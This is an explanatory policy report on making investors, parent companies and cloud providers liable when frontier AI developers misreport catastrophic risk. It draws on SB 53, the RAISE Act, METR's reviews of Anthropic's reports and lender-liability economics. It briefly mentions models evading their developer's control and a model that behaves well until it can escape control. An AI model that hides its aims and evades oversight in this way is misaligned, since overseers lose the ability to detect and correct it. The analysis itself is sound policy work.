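# Extending liability for misreported AI risk to investors, parent companies and compute providers

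## What is misreported AI risk, and why look beyond the developer for payment?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California law requires them to publish or file accounts, called risk reports here, of how their models could contribute to a catastrophe and what they do to prevent it. New York law will require the same from January 2027. A developer misreports risk when it understates the danger relative to its own evidence, whether through falsehood, omission or carelessness. An honest judgment that later proves wrong does not count as misreporting.

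A developer that misreports risk faces a small fine, while harm from that risk could cost more than everything the developer owns. One possible solution is extended liability, which makes a developer's backers pay for its harm or wrongdoing. Backers are the developer's investors, lenders, parent company and compute providers, the firms that supply the chips or cloud capacity it uses to train and run models.

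### What developers must report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legislation database AGORA). Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of affiliates such as a parent company, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A parent's revenue can therefore bring a developer under the heavier duties, but only the developer is subject to the duties and the fines.

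A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from its internal use of models. The act exempts these internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so an investor or cloud firm sees them only if the developer shares them.

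Catastrophic risk has a precise meaning in the act. It is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
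- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It makes an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because a statement must meet both conditions, a developer that sincerely believed a careless estimate would still have to show that the estimate was reasonable. On its wording, the ban therefore covers carelessness as well as lies.

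A large developer that breaks the ban owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the California Attorney General can sue to collect it. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty applies only to large ones. The act does not define a violation, so if a developer repeats one false estimate in five places, a court could count one violation or five, for a maximum penalty of $1 million or $5 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that amendments to an earlier draft, made to meet opponents' concerns, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and kept assessments of internal models from the public. The act leaves other law in place, so people injured by a model can still sue for damages.

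Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the amended act also requires large developers to identify their principal owners in a statement filed with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The filing will help a regulator identify a developer's owners, but it does not make them liable.

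The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has had no chance to enforce it. No penalty under California's SB 53 appears to have become public in that act's first eleven months.

### Disputed judgment or misstatement?

Risk reports consist largely of estimates, which are hard to prove false. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate this difficulty. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic showed it material that the public has not seen.

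Anthropic's February 2026 report said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report's claims do not cover models more capable than Opus 4.6, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

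The miscounted answer is a clear factual error, but it would make a poor case under SB 53. A court would have trouble calling the error material, because it concerned a single survey response and METR reached Anthropic's conclusion by other means.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, is a harder case because it was only partly reassuring. As Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also said it saw signs of models speeding up research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with revealing alarming information that it had no duty to disclose, on the assumption that it was not leaving out the worst. In *Review of the "Misalignment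 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR using Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither.

The dispute concerned the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on a consultancy's website, compared the section's public and private wording. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from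 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Several facts count against treating this as a misstatement under SB 53. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate. Anthropic gave its reviewer the private version, including its doubts, which suggests it did not intend to deceive. The statutory definition does not list faster research among its incidents, so a lawyer would also have to show that a statement about acceleration is a statement about catastrophic risk. But someone who read only the public sentence would have come away more certain than Anthropic was. A statement can mislead by leaving out its author's doubts, and the state would probably base its case on that omission.

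The quantity itself is also very uncertain. In a separate assessment of Anthropic as of October 2026, most of the METR team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. By Brinsa's account, the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Outsiders cannot narrow that range. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

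Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee in December that the company broadly agreed with METR's October assessment. White said the redactions removed commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers, and Anthropic accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify. White did not address METR's criticism of the August report. The two sides differ on when and why Anthropic met its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

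A reviewer with months of access found the difference between the public and private wording, which an investor or cloud firm could not have found by reading only the public report.

### A clear case in numbers

Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% chance each year that its models will cause a $100 billion loss, while undisputed evidence in its own files supports a 1% chance. The reported expected harm is $100 million a year (0.001 × $100 billion), but the evidence supports $1 billion a year (0.01 × $100 billion). The report therefore understates expected harm by $900 million a year, and the developer risks a $1 million penalty under SB 53. If the state catches one such falsehood in four, the expected penalty is $250,000.

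The $900 million is the size of the error, but the damage from the falsehood depends on how people would have acted on the true figure. Suppose a regulator who saw 1% would have pressed the developer to adopt a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk. By misreporting, the developer saves $50 million a year and exposes the public to $500 million a year in avoidable expected harm, while still risking only $1 million.

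A law could require backers to pay any of three different sums. One is the penalty the developer owes the state for the false statement, even if nobody is hurt.

Misreported risk can also harm investors. If the truth comes out and the developer's value drops by $30 billion, people who bought shares at the inflated price lose money and may sue under securities law. Many of them are backers, so backers would be claimants in that suit. SB 53 excludes these losses because it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

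The largest sum is the $100 billion in physical harm. The victims would sue for damages and have to prove that the developer's conduct caused the loss. A false report could be part of that proof, but the model could cause the same disaster even if the report were honest.

The case for making backers pay is weakest for the penalty. Every large developer can afford $1 million, and if that amount deters nobody, a legislature can raise it without making anyone else liable. The case is stronger for physical harm, because larger court awards don't help once the developer has no money left to pay them.

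### Could a developer pay?

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court might order. Such a firm has too little reason to be careful, because it weighs the cost of precautions against only the part of the loss it would bear. If the developer in the example has $20 billion in assets, its 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion loss costs it at most $200 million in expected damages. The remaining $800 million in expected losses falls on victims, or on taxpayers if the government steps in.

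Victims cannot simply collect the rest from the owners, because limited liability means that a company's owners can lose only what they invested. Someone who put $5 billion into the developer can lose at most $5 billion, however large the disaster, but keeps a full share of the profits if there is no disaster. The rule is useful because it lets people invest in companies they do not run without having to watch the managers or check whether the other shareholders could pay their part of a judgment. But it also leaves some losses with strangers who never agreed to bear them. Whether shifting those losses to backers would make a developer more careful is a separate question.

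Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. The largest single liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover losses in the low billions of dollars, and a company that holds several may have total coverage in the low tens of billions.

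Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each cover a $20 billion liability, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought that a liability of that size would plausibly bankrupt many of the startups, whose assets were mostly software, know-how and staff who could leave. Anthropic was a possible exception, since it might raise more money if its investors stayed confident. OpenAI might do the same, or its investors might rush to sell.

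Those judgments date from mid-2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Trout's figure of $20 billion for a liability was then about ten years' revenue. In November 2026 Fortune reported, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, so the same liability is now less than four months' revenue. Anthropic no longer looks clearly judgment-proof for a liability of that size.

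Anthropic could also become insolvent. The filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers whose contracts it had broken would generally compete with disaster victims for whatever remained. The disaster would also drive away customers and frighten lenders just when the company needed cash.

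Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the loss. The leading developers could probably all pay $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic property damage in SB 53. Alphabet could easily pay $20 billion, and Anthropic probably could if its investors stayed. A $100 billion judgment would hurt Alphabet badly, and Anthropic or OpenAI would need outside money on a scale that investors might well refuse after a catastrophe. Above roughly $1 trillion, no company could be relied on to pay, and many victims would go uncompensated even if backers were also liable. Extending liability can therefore help most when a loss is more than the developer can pay but no more than its backers can.

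Trout first argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem, but later came to doubt it. The usual model counts only the money a firm has now. It omits future profits, which a promising company would not want to lose in a bankruptcy and which may make it more careful than its balance sheet suggests. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash, because the race for market share influences them more. This argument rests on intuition and concerns sums that insurers might cover. It applies less to a $100 billion loss, but it does give a reason to doubt that having more money to pay damages would by itself change how a developer behaves.

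### Who stands behind the developers

Google DeepMind has the simplest arrangement, because the developer, its parent and its compute provider all belong to one corporate group. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and funds it, and it trains its models largely on Google's own chips in Google's data centres.

xAI joined SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. When xAI was still independent, Trout judged it less likely than other startups to be judgment-proof, partly because of Musk's fortune, then about $374 billion, and partly because of Colossus, its large computing cluster in Memphis. The fortune is weaker security than it looks. Musk could choose to rescue the company, but limited liability means that victims could not ordinarily make him do it. SpaceX's assets are the more natural target now, though SpaceX could raise the same defence if it keeps xAI as a separate subsidiary.

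The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through the right to appoint and remove its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held only about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and later fundraising has diluted both stakes. SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia are also large investors. Microsoft and Amazon also supply OpenAI with cloud capacity, and Oracle is another major supplier.

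Anthropic's backers overlap with its suppliers even more. Amazon and Google own minority stakes and provide much of its computing power. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. A compute provider that invests in Anthropic therefore also earns revenue from its growth. Google is also the parent of a competing frontier developer, so a rule that covered parents, investors and compute providers would apply to it in all three roles.

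## When does making a backer liable make the developer more careful?

Economists have studied this question since the 1990s, mostly for banks and polluting firms, because US courts had begun to make lenders pay to clean up their borrowers' waste. Their answers conflict. Making a backer fully liable can produce the ideal level of care or make accidents more likely, depending on what the backer can observe, who sets the terms of the deal and what kinds of accident can happen.

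If a firm can pay for all the harm it might cause, it hardly matters whether the law holds the firm or its backer liable, because the two can undo any division of a fine through the price they agree between themselves. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005) uses this result, known as the equivalence principle. The choice can matter when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm.

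### How a liable lender can weaken care

The best-known warning comes from *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995), which models an owner, a lender and a potential victim. The owner cannot pay for a bad accident. Lenders compete for business, so each charges just enough to break even. They cannot see whether the owner takes care.

An example shows how these assumptions work together. All amounts are in millions of dollars. A firm needs a loan of 100. It will be worth 200 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one, and an accident does 500 of harm to outsiders. Care costs the owner 4 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. For society, care is well worth the 4 it costs, because it avoids 25 of expected harm to outsiders (5% of 500) and 10 of expected loss to the firm (5% of 200).

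Let p be the chance of an accident, L the sum the lender must pay victims after one, and R the repayment the lender asks for. The lender collects R if there is no accident and pays L if there is. It breaks even when (1 − p)R − pL = 100, which gives

R = (100 + pL) / (1 − p)

The owner decides whether to take care after signing the loan, when R is already fixed. Taking care raises the owner's chance of keeping 200 − R by five percentage points, so it is worth 0.05 × (200 − R) to the owner. The table gives the results for a lender that expects the owner to take care.

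| Lender's liability (L) | Repayment (R) | Owner keeps if no accident | Owner's gain from care | Does the owner spend 4 on care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.26 | 94.74 | 4.74 | Yes |
| 280 | 120.00 | 80.00 | 4.00 | Only just |
| 500 | 131.58 | 68.42 | 3.42 | No |

With full liability, the lender can work out that the owner will not take care, so it charges for a 10% risk instead. The repayment rises to 166.67, the owner keeps only 33.33, and the gain from care falls to 1.67. The owner therefore does not take care, and accidents become twice as frequent.

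The lender pays victims after an accident, but can recover the expected cost from the owner only if there is no accident, because an accident leaves the firm with nothing to take. The charge doesn't fall when the owner takes more care. It reduces the owner's gain from avoiding an accident without increasing the penalty for having one.

### Partial liability and the owner's own money

In the example, the owner takes care as long as they keep at least 80, which allows liability of up to 280. With liability at 280, accidents stay at 5% and victims recover 280 of their 500. Full liability would compensate victims fully but double the number of accidents, which is why Pitchford favours partial liability.

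According to *Sharing Liability Between Banks and Firms* (Boyer and Porrini, 2007), Pitchford's own result is that the best level of lender liability equals the firm's available capital, and care declines if liability is higher or lower. The example has no such peak because its firm is worthless after an accident. If a firm still has assets after an accident, liability up to their value takes money the owner would otherwise have kept, which gives the owner a stronger reason to be careful. Above that value, the lender can recover the extra cost only by taking more from the owner when there is no accident, which weakens the owner's reason to be careful.

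When liability is between 80 and 280, the lender's expectations also affect whether the owner takes care. If liability is 200, a lender that expects care asks for about 116, and the owner takes care. A lender that expects carelessness asks for 133, and at that price the owner is careless. Competition should push lenders towards the lower price, since anyone offering it would win the business and still break even. A borrower with few alternatives could remain stuck with the higher one.

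Pitchford found that a minimum equity requirement, which makes the owner put in some of its own money, could prevent accidents as well as partial liability could, though the lender might pay the victim less. In the example, an owner who supplied 11 of the 100 and borrowed 89 would take care even if the lender were fully liable. The model treats the owner's wealth as fixed, so the conflict may be easier to escape than it looks there. A lender would have good reason to insist on a richer owner if it could.

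### If the lender can check

Suppose the lender can verify care at a cost of 2 and make it a condition of the loan. With full liability, care is worth 35 to the lender and owner together, because the lender avoids 25 of expected damages and the firm's expected value rises by 10. Care and verification cost 6 in total, so the lender and owner agree to both. The lender asks for about 134 with verified care and 167 without, and the owner is 29 better off by accepting verification.

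So far, verification has only restored care that the owner would have taken if the lender had no liability. Liability helps when the precaution is more expensive. If care costs 20, an owner and lender who bear none of the harm gain only 10 from it, so they will not spend 22, however well the lender can check. With full liability they gain 35 and go ahead. The partial limit of 280 would still be enough, but a limit below 240 would not. When the lender can check, a cap on its liability leaves some worthwhile precautions untaken.

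Boyer and Laffont (1994), in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, found that a fully liable bank that sees everything the firm does will choose the right levels of care and lending. Feess and Hege, in *Safety monitoring, capital structure, and "financial responsibility"*, studied backers whose checks only sometimes work. They found that requiring firms to have cover for the whole harm, from an insurer or a lender, could always achieve the best outcome, while other liability rules distorted how firms financed themselves.

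Better monitoring alone does not help the public. Che and Spier (*Strategic Judgment Proofing*, 2008) point out that an owner and lender who can control each other well are better at pursuing their joint interest, which, without regulation, includes keeping assets away from accident victims. Liability makes outsiders' losses part of that joint interest.

If a lender can verify care, a regulator might be able to as well, which would weaken the case for extending liability. Boyer and Porrini describe a model by Hutchison and van 't Veld in which some precautions are observable and others are not. In that model, if the state can use only one tool, requiring the observable precautions directly works better than extending liability. The case for making backers liable is stronger where they can learn things that the state cannot, or that it could learn only at greater expense.

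Most of these models also give the lender little role after it makes the loan. *Three Essays in Environmental Economics* (Anyangah, 2005) criticises them for treating the lender as a "sleeping" investor, when real backers may sit on boards, advise managers and help set strategy. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2026) found that US firms polluted more after a 1996 law reduced their lenders' liability, which is early empirical evidence that lenders are not purely passive.

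### Small accidents as evidence of care

A lender that cannot observe how careful a borrower is may still observe the results. In Pitchford's model, the only possible outcomes are a ruinous accident or no accident, so the lender learns about carelessness only when it is too late to charge the borrower for it. Lewis and Sappington (2001) allowed for many levels of damage and more flexible contracts in a comment that reuses Pitchford's title, *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* They found that a lender's wealth could then help reduce the judgment-proof problem.

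To see why, suppose the firm in the loan example may also have a small incident, which does almost no harm and leaves it worth 200. The chance of one is 10% with care and 30% without. The fully liable lender now asks for about 129 after a clean record and 149 after a small incident. If the owner takes care, the lender still breaks even, and the owner's gain from care rises from 3.42 to 7.53, well above the cost of 4. The surcharge works because careless owners pay it more often, and the owner can afford it after a small incident.

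The surcharge works only if the chance of a small incident depends on whether the owner takes care. If that chance were 10% either way, the same surcharge would leave the gain at 3.53, and the owner would again be careless.

There are also practical difficulties. Che and Spier exclude contracts in which the firm owes more when it has done badly, because such contracts are uncommon. Under them, a lender could profit by sabotaging the firm, and a borrower could misstate its results. Pitchford (2001), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, a reply under the same title, accepted that deep pockets and a lender's bargaining power soften the perverse effect, but added that firms could clean up accidents secretly, which weakens schemes that reward a clean record. Lender liability can also still reduce care when a firm can take several kinds of precaution. Pitchford suggested that monitoring, loan approval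 and mergers might matter more than clever contracts.

### Who sets the terms

In Pitchford's model, lenders have no market power. According to Anyangah's summary, Balkenborg varied the lender's bargaining power in a 2001 comment on the model and found that more lender liability leads to more accidents only when that power is below a threshold.

A powerful backer can make a firm careless by taking too much of the profit. Suppose only one lender will finance the firm in the example. The lender can ask for a repayment of 120, which leaves the owner 80 and a reason to take care, and earn an expected 14. Or it can take almost the whole 200, accept that the owner will be careless, and earn 80. Without liability, it chooses the second option.

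Making this lender liable for 500 does not change its choice, because it would have to leave the owner 80 to get the owner to take care, and that costs too much. If care is more effective and cuts the accident risk from 10% to 1%, the lender needs to leave the owner only about 44. With no liability, the lender then earns 54 with care and 80 without. With liability of 500, it earns 49 with care and 30 without, so it lowers the repayment from nearly 200 to about 156 to get the owner to take care. Any liability above about 289 has this effect. Under competition, the owner would have taken this more effective precaution at any level of liability from zero to 500.

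Research for the UK's Economic and Social Research Council reached a similar conclusion, according to the environmental news service edie in *Banks fear they could be liable for pollution caused by companies*. Competing banks may respond to liability by raising interest rates, which is a reason to keep liability low. Banks with less competition may lower rates so that borrowers can invest in precautions, which is a reason to set it high. UK banks disagreed about which way their rates would move.

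The backer also needs enough money to make the threat of a fine effective. Hiriart and Martimort consider a regulator that can reward a firm for a clean record and fine it after an accident, but cannot control its private deal with a backer. If the firm has most of the bargaining power, putting more of the backer's wealth at risk does not improve care, because the backer does not interfere with it. If the backer is dominant, it designs the deal to leave less for the firm, which reduces care. A large enough fine on the pair can correct this if the backer can pay it. Care is low when the backer is poor and improves as the backer's wealth increases, up to the level the regulator could have achieved by controlling the private deal directly. That level is still below the ideal, because the firm's effort remains hidden.

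### When the backer does not know what it is financing

Liability can also affect which projects get money. Suppose that half of all firms have a fixed 1% accident risk and half have a fixed 10% risk. A fully liable lender that could tell them apart would ask the safe firms to repay 106 and the dangerous ones 167. If it could not, it would ask both for about 135. The safe firms would then subsidise the dangerous ones, and a safe project worth 130 would not go ahead, even though its expected benefits exceed all its costs, including harm to outsiders, by about 24. Without liability, the lender would have asked every firm for 106, and the project would have gone ahead. With liability, the firms still borrowing are more dangerous on average. Hiriart and Martimort credit Heyes with showing in 1996 that liability changes the pool of firms applying for loans. But Anyangah lists Heyes among the economists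 who found that lender liability could increase precaution, so a change in the pool does not by itself show whether liability makes firms more careful.

Boyer and Laffont examined two kinds of hidden information, using a model in which a firm needs a loan in each of two periods and its safety effort in the first affects the chance of a disaster in the second. In one version, the bank can see the firm's effort but not its profit. Because the firm can understate its profit, the bank has to let it keep some of it, which benefits society but not the bank. A fully liable bank therefore counts all of a project's harm but only part of its benefit, and lends too little. Partial liability can correct the initial lending decision, but the bank may still refuse to renew loans that should be renewed.

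In the other version, the bank sees the firm's profit but not its effort. Full liability then stops too many projects and still leaves too many of the surviving firms careless. Partial liability can achieve the best result possible under these limits if the project is valuable enough. For less valuable projects, the liability needed to make the bank insist on care is so high that the bank will not lend. Boyer and Laffont conclude that the state would then need to subsidize investment as well as set a liability rule.

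Hidden information can also count in favour of extended liability. Hiriart and Martimort (2004), in *Environmental Risk Regulation and Liability under Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, modelled a firm whose production costs are hidden as well as its safety effort. Boyer and Porrini report that extended liability could improve welfare in this model even when backers compete, although it would have no value in that case if only safety effort were hidden.

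Gobert and Poitevin, in *Environmental Risks*, found that liable banks are more willing to refinance a firm that has had an accident. Refinancing could keep a useful firm in business, but an owner who expects a rescue has less to fear from an accident.

### Debt that gets paid before victims

Pitchford assumes a fixed loan size. Che and Spier let the owner choose how much to borrow and whether the lender or the accident victims get paid first if the firm fails. They found that lender liability has one benefit that is absent from Pitchford's model.

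In their example, the owner of a taxi business borrows $300 to buy a licence, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from driving. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Taking care costs the owner the equivalent of $18 and cuts the risk of an accident from 20% to 10%.

If the debt is senior, meaning that the lender is paid before any victim, the lender can always recover the $300 by taking the licence, so it charges no interest. The owner stands to lose the full $200 of earnings in an accident, which makes care worth $20 to the owner, who therefore takes it. If victims are paid first, the lender may lose its money, so it asks for $333 in repayment. The owner then has only $167 to lose, so care is worth $16.70 and the owner doesn't take it. If the lender is also liable for the rest of the victims' losses, it asks for $389, and care is worth only about $11 to the owner. For a loan of fixed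 size, lender liability therefore gives the owner the least incentive to take care of the three rules.

But an owner who can borrow more will do so. By also pledging the $200 of future earnings, the owner can take that money out of the business at once, which leaves nothing for victims to claim and gives the owner no reason to take care. Lender liability removes the advantage of doing this, because the lender would charge for the harm it expects to pay for. Che and Spier therefore find lender liability better than no rule, even though it makes the owner less careful for any given loan. They prefer a rule that repays the lender before victims for only the $300 the business needs, and after victims for anything more. This keeps the loan cheap and stops the owner from borrowing in order to leave victims with nothing. Fewer accidents happen under this rule, although victims receive less after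 an accident.

Che and Spier extend the argument to outside shareholders. In the first loan example, an investor who paid 100 for shares would want about 53% of the firm if the investor bore no liability and 66% if the investor bore full liability. The founder would keep the same amounts as under the loan and would again stop taking care. Che and Spier think shareholder liability may be desirable if shareholders have enough control over the firm, but consider passive shareholders more typical.

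Their model also covers rented assets. A parent might own the valuable equipment and lease it to a subsidiary that runs the dangerous activity. An AI developer that rents its chips from a cloud firm is in a similar position, because its victims could not seize the chips.

### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

The leading independent developers probably have more bargaining power than Balkenborg's weak borrower. Anthropic and OpenAI each have several large backers, so if one demanded a high price for bearing liability, the developer could turn to another. That resembles Pitchford's competitive market, in which extended liability can backfire. A small developer that depended on a single cloud firm would have less bargaining power, and liability might then lead the cloud firm to offer terms that left the developer money for safety.

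Google DeepMind fits neither case. Alphabet owns it outright, so no separate founder has a share that would shrink if Alphabet became liable. Alphabet can also order precautions directly. Of all frontier developers' arrangements with their backers, this one is closest to the case in which full liability works best, although Alphabet's managers could still know less about a model than the people who built it.

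The perverse price effect may be small for a rich developer. In the earlier case, a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion loss, so backers liable for the other $80 billion would face an expected cost of $800 million a year. If they passed all of it on to a developer with Anthropic's revenue, about $17 billion a quarter, the charge would be a little over 1% of annual revenue. If the annual chance of the loss were 10%, the charge would be about 12%. Revenue is only a rough guide to what the owners stand to lose, but a charge of 1% of revenue would seldom decide whether a precaution was worth taking.

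The price effect also applies mainly to new investment. Existing investors cannot renegotiate the price they paid for their shares, so new liability would give them a reason to press the developer to be more careful without reducing the founders' stake. But frontier developers raise money so often that the next round of investors would soon demand terms that reflect the risk.

The cost of care may matter more. Some safeguards are cheap compared with a developer's revenue, but delaying a model for several months to test it could cost far more, especially if a competitor used the time to take customers. A developer is unlikely to accept such a delay just because it has slightly more or less to lose in a disaster. Liability would have to make backers insist on the delay, which they could do only if they could tell whether the developer had done what it agreed to do.

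Backers could fairly easily verify some precautions, such as whether an outside evaluator had tested a model before release or whether the developer had limited access to its most dangerous capabilities. It is much harder to confirm that a model has no harmful aims or, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed, that an estimate of catastrophic risk is sound. If contracts reward only the easily verified precautions, a developer may neglect the others, which is one way Pitchford's perverse effect could return.

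Checking can be worthwhile even when it is expensive. In the loan example, full liability would justify spending up to 31 to verify care that costs 4. Five backers could each pay 2 for their own check and still leave a large gain. But each would prefer to rely on the others, and an investor with a small share of the liability might not check at all. A large investor or compute provider has more reason to pay for checking, and it can demand the access it needs to check as a condition of supplying money or chips, without waiting for a new law.

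Small incidents could help backers judge some risks but not others. If a model's safeguards often fail to stop minor cyberattacks, they may well fail against a serious one, so a backer could reasonably charge more or demand changes after several such failures. The developer would then have a reason to keep them quiet. New York's reporting duty would limit this secrecy only for incidents that meet the legal definition. Misalignment is harder to judge from small incidents. A model that behaved well until it had a good chance of escaping control would produce none, so its backers could learn very little from a clean record about how careful the developer had been.

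## Would a liable backer make risk reports more honest?

A developer can be careful and still publish a flattering report, or report honestly and still release a dangerous model. A rule that makes developers more careful may therefore not make their reports more honest. Whether a liable backer would improve the reports depends largely on what it has to pay for. If it pays for physical harm, it has a reason to find out how dangerous the models are, but no reason to tell the public. If it pays the penalty for false statements, it has a reason to prevent them, which it can do by getting the report either corrected or shortened.

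### What a backer can do about a false report

A backer has the most influence before it hands over money or chips. It can ask for the test results behind a risk estimate, question the staff who produced them and bring in its own experts. Investors already do similar checks, known as due diligence, on a company's finances. The contract can then let the backer keep auditing the developer and, if a report proves false, stop payments, cut off computing power or claim money back.

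Such terms have precedents. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how US regulators already require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with outside companies and to pressure companies that break the rules.

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor chiefly benefit from. Gatekeepers are parties that can block a wrong by withholding their support, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts. A compute provider has a similar power, because nobody can train a frontier model without chips.

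Backers only partly fit this description. An accountant earns a fee, but an investor owns part of the company and gains when a reassuring report raises its value. A cloud firm that cuts off a large customer loses revenue. A backer's refusal has little effect if the developer can get money or chips elsewhere.

Gatekeepers may also be unnecessary. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is very hard to justify, because its supporters must show that adding it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than relying on the liability of the firm and its staff. For false risk reports, nobody has yet tried the simpler remedy of a large penalty on the developer.

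### The price of admitting risk

Holding backers liable for harm can make lying more profitable for a developer. Consider the developer with $20 billion in assets that reports a 0.1% annual chance of a $100 billion loss when its files support 1%. Suppose its backers must cover the $80 billion it could not pay, and they pass the expected cost on to it. They would charge it $800 million a year if they knew the true risk, but only $80 million if they believed the report.

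Understating the risk therefore saves the developer $720 million a year in financing costs, on top of the $50 million it saves by avoiding the safeguard a regulator would have demanded. Without backer liability, it would have saved only the $50 million. The developer now has about fifteen times as much to gain from misreporting, and it has to mislead its backers as well as the state.

A contract could cancel that $770 million gain by charging the developer for each false annual report. If the backers have a one-in-four chance of uncovering the falsehood, the charge would need to be about $3.1 billion. If better checking raised that chance to three in four, about $1 billion would be enough. The developer could afford either sum, and would owe it for the false report itself, before any disaster had used up its assets. US courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that punish rather than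 compensate, so the parties might have to write the charge as a change in the price of shares or computing power.

### Why a liable backer may prefer not to look

Some rules make a helper liable only if it knew about the wrong, so a backer is safer if it asks no questions. For example, a backer that had read only the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report could truthfully say it knew nothing of the doubts in the private one. Extending liability to what a backer should have known would remove the advantage of not asking, but courts would then have to decide how much checking was enough.

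Another option is to make the backer liable whether or not it knew about the misreporting. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, found that this kind of rule, when applied to companies whose employees commit crimes, can discourage a company from policing its staff. Policing deters some employees, which reduces the number of crimes the company pays for. But it also produces evidence of the crimes that still happen, which makes the company more likely to pay for each of them. If the second effect is larger, the company is better off not policing.

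Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call this second effect "liability enhancement". Their example is a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls to prevent fraud. The recordings deter some brokers from fraud, but prosecutors can demand them and use them against the firm, which cannot withhold them on the ground of self-incrimination. Arlen and Kraakman say their conclusions apply wherever one party acts for another. Investors do not employ the developer, but if they were liable, they too would pay for the conduct of a party they can monitor only at a cost.

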